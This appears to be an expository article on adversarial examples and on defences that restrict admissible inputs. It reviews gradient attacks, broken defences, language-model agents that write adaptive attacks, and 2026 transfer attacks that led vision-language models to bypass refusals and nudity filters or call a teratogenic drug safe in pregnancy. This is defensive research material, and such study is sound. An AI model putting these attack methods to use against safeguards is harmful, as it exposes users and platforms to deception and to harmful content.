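# Restricting admissible inputs as a defence against adversarial examples

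## What an adversarial example is, and the argument for refusing inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a machine-learning model err. The model, which might sort photographs, screen email for spam or approve loans, has learned from data a rule that turns an input into an answer. That rule gives wrong answers on some inputs, and an attacker looks for them. Most researchers try to repair the model so that fewer such inputs exist. The alternative is to leave the model alone and restrict which inputs reach it. A system might accept only signed data from known sources, only a short list of permitted inputs, or only inputs that look normal, and refuse everything else. The inputs that a system will pass to its model are its admissible set, and the test it uses to select them is its admission rule.

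Researchers use "adversarial example" in two senses. The broad sense is the definition just given, which *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) also adopts. The input needs no special property under this definition, but an adversary must have supplied it. The narrow sense covers only inputs made by slightly changing one that the model had handled correctly. It dates back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that they could make a classifier give a correctly classified photograph a new label by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the narrow sense. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses roughly the same sense in its taxonomy, which lists such inputs under "evasion attacks" and requires them to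 resemble an original.

A spam email written from scratch to get past a filter is adversarial only in the broad sense, because there is no original for it to resemble. The broad sense is the relevant one for deciding which inputs to admit, because the defence has to handle any input it receives.

### Measuring a small change

The narrow sense needs a measure of "small". Write an image as a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), each between 0 and 1, and write the attacker's change as a second list, δ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three usual measures, which belong to a family called ℓp norms:

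- ℓ0 counts the entries that changed, however large each change was. (For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so altering all three colour values of one pixel counts once.)
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). It can stay small when a great many entries each move a little.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single entry, max |δᵢ|. Every entry may move, but none by more than the limit.

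The largest change that an attacker is assumed to make, in whichever norm, is the perturbation budget, ε. The worst case within the budget is then

δ* = argmax L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. In words: of all the changes the budget allows, take the one that hurts the model most. Solving this exactly is NP-hard in general, as Gilmer and colleagues note, so attackers approximate. A failed search therefore does not show that no harmful δ exists.

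No norm matches human judgement very well. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a large change under all three norms, but it looks trivial to a person. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, add that stickers and changes of lighting easily exceed any plausible ℓ2 limit without changing the meaning of a picture. Removing the limit altogether is worse, because the attacker could then repaint one road sign as another, and no classifier could be expected to recover the original.

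### Why small changes work: a linear example

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, s(x) = w·x + b, and classifies x by the sign of the result. A change δ to the input moves the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, each entry can move the score by at most ε|wᵢ|, which happens when the attacker shifts that entry by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The best attack is therefore δ = ε·sign(w), which moves the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or εmn if the weights have average absolute value m. The total effect thus grows in proportion to n even though the limit on each entry stays fixed.

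Take a small colour image, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. Let every weight have size 0.01 and let ε be 8/255, eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The score can move by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

The attack moves an image with a score of 0.5, on the correct side of the line, to −0.46, on the wrong side. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017, because pushes in random directions mostly cancel. A model can therefore be very stable under noise and still fail under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used the attack, with an ε of 0.25, on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99%.

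If the attacker controls only 100 of the 3,072 inputs, the same sum gives 100 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.03, and the image with a score of 0.5 is safe. This is a simple case of the argument for restricting inputs. However, the restriction helps only if something also limits the values the attacker can give the remaining inputs. If those 100 inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, they can move the score by as much as 1.0, which is more than the whole image could under the small budget.

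Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same approach to work. Their "fast gradient sign method" replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in each component of x, and sets δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL). With ε at 0.25, the method made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits.

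### What attackers are free to do

A norm budget is one assumption about how much an attacker can change an input, and not obviously a good one. Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by the inputs they can submit, and ask for a plausible example of each type.

| Attacker's freedom | What the attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A randomly drawn ordinary input, with a change that nobody can see | None found |
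| Content-preserving change | A randomly drawn ordinary input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter by cropping it or re-filming a television |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Someone banned from a site passes its face-recognition cameras in a disguise that the guards do not notice |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | A spammer gets an advertisement through a filter |
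| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product in which an attacker would need the change to be invisible and could not find one, so that cell of the table is empty. Yet nearly every defence paper they surveyed assumed an attacker with a random starting point and a small norm budget, and the closest match for that in the table is the empty cell. Spam and pirated streams, by contrast, are common attacks, and the people behind them don't care whether the result looks like an original.

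In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and came to a similar view. They concluded that most of the attackers who mattered could not make tiny changes to the numbers entering the model, but were free to make larger ones.

Attackers also differ in what they know. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) describes the two standard cases. With white-box access, the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the model's parameter values, and so can run a copy of the model and compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker knows neither and at best can send inputs and observe answers. An attacker who can query the target can still use its answers to label a set of inputs, train a substitute model on them, and attack the substitute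 with white-box methods. The resulting inputs often fool the target too. Carlini and Wagner cite this transfer as a reason to assume white-box access.

Sometimes an attacker does not even need the substitute model. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the strongest defended model for handwritten digits by drawing a single line across each image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model. The median number of queries before the model made a mistake was six.

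What an attacker knows about a model is separate from how they can deliver inputs to it. Some attackers can give the model a file they made, while others can only change what is in front of a sensor, and those changes must still work after the camera and its software have processed them. An attacker's reach is the set of inputs they can actually present to the system, given their access, tools and aims. Evtimov and colleagues observed that having to use physical objects instead of raw pixels makes an attack considerably harder, but not impossible.

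### When an attack succeeds

Three sets of inputs settle whether an attack is possible. Let E be the model's error set, the inputs on which it gives a wrong answer that would serve the attacker. Let R be the attacker's reach and A the admissible set. The attacker needs one input that lies in all three:

E ∩ R ∩ A ≠ ∅.

A defence can work on any of them. Robust training tries to shrink E by training the model on worst-case changed inputs. Certificates also concern E. The position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes them as marking out regions around particular samples and guaranteeing that no adversarial example lies inside. Securing the channel, for example with a sealed camera housing or an encrypted link between a sensor and the computer that reads it, shrinks R, and admission rules shrink A.

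The condition concerns only whether the input exists, but an attacker also has to find it. Having only black-box access slows that search, and limits on repeated attempts help too. Evtimov and colleagues report that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system, and suggest cutting off anyone who sends several bad inputs in a row. Such a lockout delays attackers but does not empty the intersection.

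### The argument for restriction

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptography and machine learning, makes the most explicit recent case for restricting admissible inputs. In its example, a bank uses a model to decide on loans. Bob, an applicant whose real finances would not qualify, uploads a bank statement that looks ordinary on the page but contains hidden text in the PDF. The text makes the model misread his assets, and it approves the loan. If the bank accepted only statements with proof that they came unaltered from the website of an approved institution, Bob could not get his doctored PDF to the model.

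Juels and Koushanfar (2024), in *Props for Machine-Learning Security*, had made the same argument two years earlier with much the same loan example. (Ari Juels is also an editor of the survey, so these are hardly two independent endorsements.)

Neither work lays the reasoning out step by step. Set out in full, it needs four premises:

1. A hostile input must get into the system to do harm.
2. The admission rule stops every input that the attacker can make or shape.
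3. The model is right on the inputs that remain.
4. Enough legitimate inputs pass for the system to do its job.

If all four premises hold, the system works and the attacker cannot make it err. Premise 1 is close to a definition, at least for attacks on a finished model rather than on its training data. The argument depends mainly on the other three.

Premise 2 includes the words "make or shape" because an attacker may be able to influence what a genuine source sends without forging anything. Allen and colleagues concede this for software agents that gather their own material, since a social-media platform can be authentic while its users write whatever they like in their posts. They think the risk is smaller for the bank statement, because Bob can alter a genuine statement only by moving real money through a real account. That is plausible, but it is an intuition. They list how to measure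 an attacker's ability to build adversarial inputs out of authenticated data as an open research question, and neither they nor Juels and Koushanfar report an experiment on it.

Premise 3 is needed because, even if the rule stops everything the attacker can make or shape, the attacker can still choose among genuine inputs. Bob may hold accounts at five banks and submit whichever genuine statement the model misreads. Gilmer and colleagues call the general version the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and relies on ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong. Any model with a non-zero error rate is open to this attack, and a source check does not help because all of those inputs are genuine.

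Premises 2 and 3 can partly substitute for each other. If the model were right on every admissible input, it would not matter who sent the inputs, and premise 2 would be unnecessary. If instead the rule excluded everything the attacker could make or shape, the model would make only its natural mistakes, though the attacker could still gain something by choosing among them. Real proposals rely on one premise or the other, so it is useful to identify which one each proposal needs.

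Premise 4 is needed because a system that refuses everything satisfies the other three and is useless. Gluch and colleagues formalise the requirement for a classifier that may decline to answer. Completeness means that it declines on at most a fraction δ of honest inputs, where δ is now a small probability rather than the attacker's change. Soundness means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it either answers correctly or declines on hostile inputs. Soundness covers premises 2 and 3, completeness is premise 4, and a useful defence needs both.

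### Three kinds of rule, and what refusal means

Admission rules differ in what they examine. A source-based rule checks, for instance with a digital signature, where an input came from and whether anyone has altered it since. It does not inspect the content, so whether it works depends on whether premise 2 is true.

A rule by format or size accepts only inputs of a certain shape, such as one of forty menu options or a form with six numeric fields, each within a range. An attacker can fill in the form too, so the rule depends on premise 3. The rule is attractive because, if the set of allowed inputs is small enough, each one can be checked in advance. But it makes premise 4 harder to satisfy, because much of what people want from a model does not fit such a restricted format.

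A rule based on appearance refuses inputs whose content looks abnormal or adversarial. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot call checking inputs "perhaps the most obvious defense" and give the example of a camera, whose optics cannot produce certain extreme contrasts between neighbouring pixels, so an image containing them did not come directly from the camera. They caution that such checks are specific to one domain and may only make adversarial examples harder to produce. Where no simple physical test exists, the rule is usually another trained model, a detector, which makes errors of its own. Evtimov and colleagues expect such detectors to be vulnerable to adversarial examples too. They also found that, in the systems they examined, the methods for keeping out invalid inputs were less robust than the models they protected, partly because nobody could say exactly what a valid input was.

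Refusing an input is different from cleaning it. Ordinary software does both. For example, a program rejects data too long for its allotted memory, while a web form strips out characters that a database might run as commands. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction for model defences, between detection, which rejects a manipulated input, and purification, which tries to remove the manipulation so that the model can still use the input.

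Cleaning inputs and refusing them affect the three sets quite differently. A cleaner g turns every input x into g(x), and the model runs on the result. No input is refused, so A is unchanged, and the attacker now looks for an x that causes an error in the cleaner and model combined. Cleaning therefore changes the error set, even though it happens before the model runs. A program that copies six numbers out of a bank statement and discards the rest of the file is a borderline case. It cleans the file, but the model then receives only six numbers, as it would under a strict format rule.

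When the detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) fires, it refuses the input, returning no label and not recovering the clean original. The case then goes to a fallback, such as human review for content moderation, a further identity check for a face-recognition lock, or a safe stop for a self-driving car. Each refusal causes extra work or delay, which is another reason premise 4 matters. Premise 1 also has a gap, because refusing an input can itself do harm. Someone who only wants the car to stop can set off the detector without fooling the car's model.

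## How defences were proposed and broken

People evaded classifiers long before anyone attacked an image model. Spammers reworded their messages until filters let them through. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed this as a game in which the spammer makes the easiest change that gets a message past the filter, and the filter's designer adjusts the rule to account for it. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues used calculus instead of trial and error. They computed how a malware detector's score depended on each feature of a PDF file, then changed the features to make the file look harmless. As Carlini and Wagner point out, a malware detector is useless if slight changes can make a malicious file pass as benign while it still does its damage.

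The attack that Christian Szegedy and colleagues used on photographs in the same year was also a search guided by gradients. Given a photograph x and a false label t, they looked for a new image x′ that made

c·‖x′ − x‖₂² + Lₜ(x′)

as small as possible, where Lₜ is the loss measured against the false label. The first term penalises visible change, and the second is small when the model answers t. They repeated the search with different values of the constant c to find the smallest change that still worked.

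That takes a lot of computing. The fast gradient sign method needs only one step. To get a chosen false label, the attacker moves down the gradient of the loss for that label, instead of up the gradient of the loss for the correct one:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓLₜ(x)).

Goodfellow and colleagues reported an average confidence of 97.6% on the digits that the method caused their network to misclassify, so a rule that refused inputs whenever the model's confidence was low would have caught few of these errors. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), the errors fill continuous stretches along the direction of the step rather than tiny isolated pockets. This makes them plentiful and helps explain why several models often misclassify the same input.

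A single gradient step is fast but crude. Carlini and Wagner tried it on an undefended classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with false labels picked at random, and it worked on 2% of images. Taking many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change within ε, worked on 99%. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack in later evaluations, is a version of this repeated step. The difference in success rates matters because several designers tested their defences with weak attacks and mistook the results for evidence of security.

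### Defensive distillation

The first defence that looked really strong was defensive distillation. A classifier's last layer turns raw scores z, one for each class, into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

T, the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value pulls the probabilities closer together. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave to each training image, such as 80% for a seven and 20% for a one. They used those probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size, again at a high temperature, then ran it at a temperature of 1. They reported that the success rate of attacks fell from 95% to under 0.5%, and that the gradients attackers use shrank by a factor of 10³⁰.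 *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

The shrunken gradients explain the result, but they don't make the model safer. Training at T = 100 divides every score by 100, and the network compensates by learning scores about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured their average size at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the network then runs at T = 1, the scores are no longer divided. With two classes whose scores differ by 5, the losing class gets a probability of about 0.7%. If the scores differ by 500, it gets about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient rounds to zero as well, so an attack that follows it makes no progress, even though all the inputs that the model gets wrong still exist.

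Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, adapted an existing attack to work against distillation. They divided the scores by T before applying softmax, which restored the gradient, and made two smaller changes. The attack's success rate at giving handwritten digits a chosen false label rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with changes to 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Because they had tuned the attack for distillation, this comparison makes the ordinary network look slightly more robust than it is, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

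A month later Carlini and Wagner published stronger attacks, one for each of the three norms, and all three succeeded on 100% of the images they tried. The distillation temperature had almost no correlation with the size of the change the new ℓ2 attack needed (−0.05), although raising it from T = 1 to T = 100 had cut the older attack's success from 91% to 0.5%. Dividing by T did not make the fast gradient sign method effective again, for reasons Carlini and Wagner could not explain, so anyone who had tried only that repair would have concluded that distillation worked.

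Papernot and colleagues had tested distillation against attacks that were not designed to defeat it. Such a test shows that an existing attack fails, perhaps for a superficial reason, but not whether a slightly modified attack would succeed. Carlini and Wagner therefore urged designers to find out why an attack fails before relying on the result. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, and a defence's security remains untested until it has been evaluated against such an attack.

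### Hidden gradients

Distillation was one case of a common pattern. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defences hid the gradient, which made the attacker's search fail but left the error set E about as large as before. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of robust training, held up but achieved only modest accuracy under attack, 47% for one and, at half the perturbation budget, 15% for the other.

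A gradient can go missing because the defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. Call that step g and the model f, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). Designers usually build g to leave ordinary images almost unchanged, which means that g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can therefore run the whole system normally to get its answer, but pretend that g did nothing when computing the gradient:

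∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at the point g(x).

Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the search still finds an adversarial example. If g changes its input too much for this to work, the attacker replaces g with a smooth function that resembles it, again only when computing the gradient.

Other defences make random choices each time they run, so a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Here the attacker averages. If t is a random transformation of the image, then the gradient of the average result equals the average of the gradients:

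∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)),

and a modest number of draws is often enough. A few defences run a long internal loop, through which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that it would leave alone.

For several defences, Athalye and colleagues report both the accuracy the designers measured under attack and the accuracy that remained under the new attacks.

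| Defence | What it does to the image | Designers' figure | New figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with robust training | The same | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compresses it, for example, or rebuilds it from patches of clean images | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes its size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
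| PixelDefend | Moves it towards images that a generative model rates as more probable | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the resizing defence had considered an attacker who allowed for many random choices at once, but dismissed the attack as computationally impossible. Averaging over the random choices made it possible. Another team had randomly switched off parts of the network and tested this defence against a single gradient step computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step and reduced accuracy to zero. The 30% in the second row does not show that the encoding helped, because robust training without it did better. The encoding's designers had trained the network on examples from a weak attack, and it learned to resist only that attack.

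A careful reader could have suspected some of this from the original papers. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that does worse against black-box attacks has probably interfered with the white-box attack's search. Thermometer encoding showed this sign. Its accuracy was 80% under its designers' white-box attack, but 67% on adversarial examples made on a different model. It is equally suspicious if one-step attacks beat many-step attacks, if random guessing finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, or if the model keeps some accuracy when the attacker may change the image without limit.

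This record matters for restricting inputs because most of the seven defences acted on the input. Five were cleaners, which altered the image before the model classified it. One of their transformations reduced the number of colour levels, the idea behind a defence called feature squeezing. A sixth defence was a detector, which its inventors had not intended as a full defence but believed was hard to evade. An attacker who knew nothing of the detector could evade it with adversarial examples made to fool the plain model with high confidence, so no adaptive attack was needed.

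### Thirteen more defences

Designers took the criticism seriously. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share of new defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors, to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then selected thirteen recent defences from the top conferences, aiming for variety rather than a random sample, and reported the results for every one. They circumvented all thirteen and reduced most of them to the accuracy of a model with no added defence.

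Most of the thirteen defences had already been tested against some form of adaptive attack, but the designers had often borrowed one that broke an earlier defence and had not worked out how to adapt it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence deliberately hides the gradient by keeping the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient at any one point is meaningless. Combined with robust training, the defence had a claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the gradient over a wider neighbourhood by averaging across 20,000 random changes to the image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Robust training alone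 would have kept far more accuracy, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had removed the protection it was meant to improve.

The Odds are Odd, which proposed a detector, bears more directly on admission rules. The detector adds random noise to an image and refuses the image if the model's scores shift more than they normally would. The paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8/255. It caught them because some standard attacks stop just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the answer back, and others make the model abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems by adjusting the hostile image until the model's scores for it matched those for an ordinary image of another class. The detector then caught 17% of attacks, and a more elaborate version with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector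 caught none, though it still refused some ordinary images by mistake.

Some of the other failures were almost accidental. One complex classifier relied so heavily on random sampling that it misread some unaltered test digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong. Another defence passed its scores through log(exp(y)), which equals y but made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing that step broke the defence. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

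Defences were still being broken after 2020. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Nicholas Carlini described a defence from a leading security conference that had 92% accuracy on ordinary images. When he ran the designers' own attack, accuracy went up. He changed one character in the code so that the attack moved against the gradient instead of along it, and accuracy dropped to 5%.

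In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) used a similar reversal against a defence for black-box settings. A black-box attacker who can see a model's scores tries small changes to the input and keeps those that narrow the correct answer's lead. The defence distorts the reported scores, without changing the answer, so that over some ranges the lead seems to grow when it is shrinking. Fu and colleagues had the attacker switch between keeping apparent improvements and keeping apparent setbacks whenever progress stalled, and accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. They then proposed a replacement whose distortion jumps too often for this to work, and reported that it withstood their own adaptive attacks. That is encouraging, but nearly all the designers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke could also have reported that their defences withstood their own adaptive attacks.

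### Language models that write the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed an attack fitted to it. Five years later, language models could do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 working implementations of published image defences, along with 24 tidier versions written as exercises for a Google self-study course. Language-model agents received the code for each defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. An agent succeeded if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on ordinary images.

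Like a human expert, the agents first got the defended model running, then made it differentiable, took one fast gradient sign step to check that the gradient was useful, and finally extended the attack to many steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the first group on real code, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11, so 29 of its 40 failures came before it had attacked anything. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow software library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacks. A defence's survival against one of these agents is therefore weak evidence that it is robust. Successful attacks also call for some caution, because Carlini and colleagues may have run a simplified version of a defence or chosen poor settings for it.

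The conference version of the work, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, against 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two did about equally well on the exercises (79% and 75%). Several agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Language models have improved a great deal since these mid-2025 results, so the figures are better treated as a lower bound for current models. In the first round, an attempt already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, whereas Carlini said in his talk that he needs about two days to judge one. AI agents have since been used against the safeguards of language models themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised attacks that beat more than 30 published methods, and the paper proposes such attacks as the minimum that any new defence should have to withstand.

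### Attacks on vision-language models in 2026

Old attacks still work on new models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images, without any access to their parameters. They worked instead on public image encoders known as CLIP models. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Zhang and colleagues chose a source picture and a target, then solved

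maximise Σ sim(f(x), f(target)) over the encoders f, subject to ‖x − source‖∞ ≤ ε,

where sim measures how closely two lists agree. The result looks to a person much like the source, while the encoders treat it as the target. The target can also be a phrase, such as "fake news". They used projected gradient descent and usually set ε to 8/255, then showed the finished images to the commercial models.

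| What the attacker wanted | Altered images | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model calls a photograph of a real historical event fake | 8 | 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |
| The model names a chosen celebrity instead of the one shown | 90 | 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 54.4% (Grok 4.2) |
| The model fails to name the celebrity shown | 90 | 84.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 95.6% (Grok 4.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) |
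| The model redraws a nude photograph as a cartoon, which it would normally refuse to do | 100 | 70% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview, teddy bear as target) | 100% (Grok Imagine, doll as target) |

In another test, they altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes birth defects, so that the encoders represented it like a prenatal supplement. Every response from five of six models described it as safe to take during pregnancy. That attack needed a budget of 32/255 because the models read the text on the packet.

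Newer versions have replaced these models, and the attacks had limits even then. Zhang and colleagues chose sources and targets by hand, and an attentive viewer can sometimes see faint traces of the target. When they altered the photograph in a screenshot of a news article but not the text, the attack failed on every model. But the team used no new algorithm and made little effort to hide the changes, and a real attacker could test variants on a private account until one worked.

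These attacks also come close to filling a gap that Gilmer and colleagues found in 2018, when they could not name a real product in which an attacker needed an invisible change. Here the user and the model look at the same picture, and the deception depends on the user seeing nothing wrong with it. (It is still not quite the attacker that most defence papers assume, because this one chooses the starting picture.)

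Content filters did no better than the models. Two commercial nudity detectors flagged all ten original explicit photographs, with average confidence above 98%, but both passed the altered versions as neutral. Zhang and colleagues made the altered images using public encoders, not the detectors. An admission rule based on appearance can therefore fail on the same image as the model it protects, even when nobody has attacked the rule itself.

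Zhang and colleagues do not expect anyone to make the models themselves robust soon. The remedies they mention for the wider system include cryptographic checks that tie an image to the camera that took it, though they call this hypothetical for now. Such checks do not depend on what the picture shows, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

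## Accepting only signed inputs

A system that verifies which camera took an image would normally use a digital signature, a short string that the camera computes from the image and a secret key and sends with the image. Anyone can test whether the signature matches the image, but only someone with the secret key can produce a matching signature.

### How a signature works

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the standard definition, in which a signature scheme consists of three procedures:

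- Key generation produces a private signing key, sk, and a public verification key, vk.
- Signing takes sk and a message m, and produces a signature σ.
- Verification takes vk, m and σ, and either accepts or rejects.

A scheme that Leslie Lamport devised in the 1970s shows how this is possible. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, here 256 bits. Computing the hash is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given hash. The signer picks 256 pairs of random numbers as the private key and publishes the hashes of all 512 numbers as the public key. To sign a message, the signer hashes it and reveals one number from each pair as the signature, the first if the corresponding bit of the hash is 0 and the second if it is 1. To check the signature, the recipient hashes the message, hashes each revealed number, and compares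 the results with the corresponding published hashes.

The hash of a different message typically differs from the hash of the signed message in about half its bits. To forge a signature, an attacker needs the number that the signer kept secret for each of those bits, but has only that number's hash. Each key can safely sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal more of the numbers. Commonly used schemes have much shorter signatures and let a signer reuse the key.

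All of these schemes are meant to be unforgeable. Suppose an attacker knows the public key and can ask for signatures on as many messages as they like. The scheme is unforgeable if no efficient attacker can then sign a message that the signer never signed, except with negligible probability. "Efficient" means that the attacker's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length n, and "negligible" means that the probability eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. (Goldwasser and colleagues use a slightly stronger version, which also rules out new signatures on old messages.)

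The definition allows forgeries to exist. In Lamport's scheme every message has a valid signature, and an attacker with unlimited time could find it by trying every possible string. The definition also does not count a signature as a forgery if the attacker persuaded the signer to make it.

### The simplest defence

Let h be a model that nobody has made robust. The defender arranges for a trusted source to sign each input, and runs

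F(x, σ) = h(x) if Verify(vk, x, σ) accepts, and otherwise refuses.

Accepting only signed inputs limits the overlap between the admissible set A and the attacker's reach R, because the attacker can present only those admissible inputs that the source has actually signed. The rule does not remove adversarial examples from A. Every x has some signature that would pass, so A contains a signed version of every adversarial example. The error set E is also unchanged, because the model is the same.

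Garg, Jha and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019). They begin with any classification task and a classifier h that errs on a small fraction α of ordinary inputs, but on a much larger fraction β when an attacker may alter them. Inputs are strings of bits, and the attacker's budget is the number of bits they may change. In their attack game, a referee draws an input x with its correct label y and gives both to the attacker, who can also query the classifier and draw more examples. The attacker returns an input x′ and wins if the changes are within budget and the classifier mislabels it. The attacker loses if the classifier refuses an altered input, but refusing an unaltered one counts as an error.

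In their first construction, Garg and colleagues replace each input x with the pair (x, σ), where σ is a signature on x, and use the classifier F. If the attacker leaves x alone and changes σ, F rejects the input when the new signature is invalid and returns h(x), the same answer as before, when it is valid. If the attacker changes x to an adversarial example x′, they must forge a signature for x′, which an efficient attacker can almost never do. The attacker therefore succeeds only on the fraction α of inputs that h already got wrong.

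### Removing the public key

The argument so far is sound, but it does not describe a standard learning problem, because a learner normally sees only labelled examples and F also needs the key vk. Garg and colleagues point out that if the learner could receive such extra information, it might as well receive a perfect classifier, which would make the problem trivial. Another difficulty is that nobody can generate the examples without the private key.

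Garg and colleagues solve both problems by generating a new key pair for every example and including the public key in the input, which becomes (x, σ, vk). The classifier reads the key from the input, and anyone can generate examples. But an attacker can now generate their own key pair, sign x′ with the private key, and replace vk with the matching public key, so the new signature passes verification.

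To stop this, Garg and colleagues encode the public key with an error-correcting code. The code adds redundancy so that a decoder can recover the original key even after someone has changed up to a fixed fraction ρ of the bits. If the encoded key is n bits long, an attacker who changes at most ρn bits cannot affect the key that the classifier recovers. To succeed, they would have to forge a signature under the original key, as in the first construction.

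The theorem then gives different limits for two kinds of attacker:

- An efficient attacker who may change up to ρn bits succeeds with probability at most α plus a negligible amount.
- An attacker with unlimited computing power succeeds with probability at least β, using only the changes that would have fooled h plus enough to rewrite the signature.

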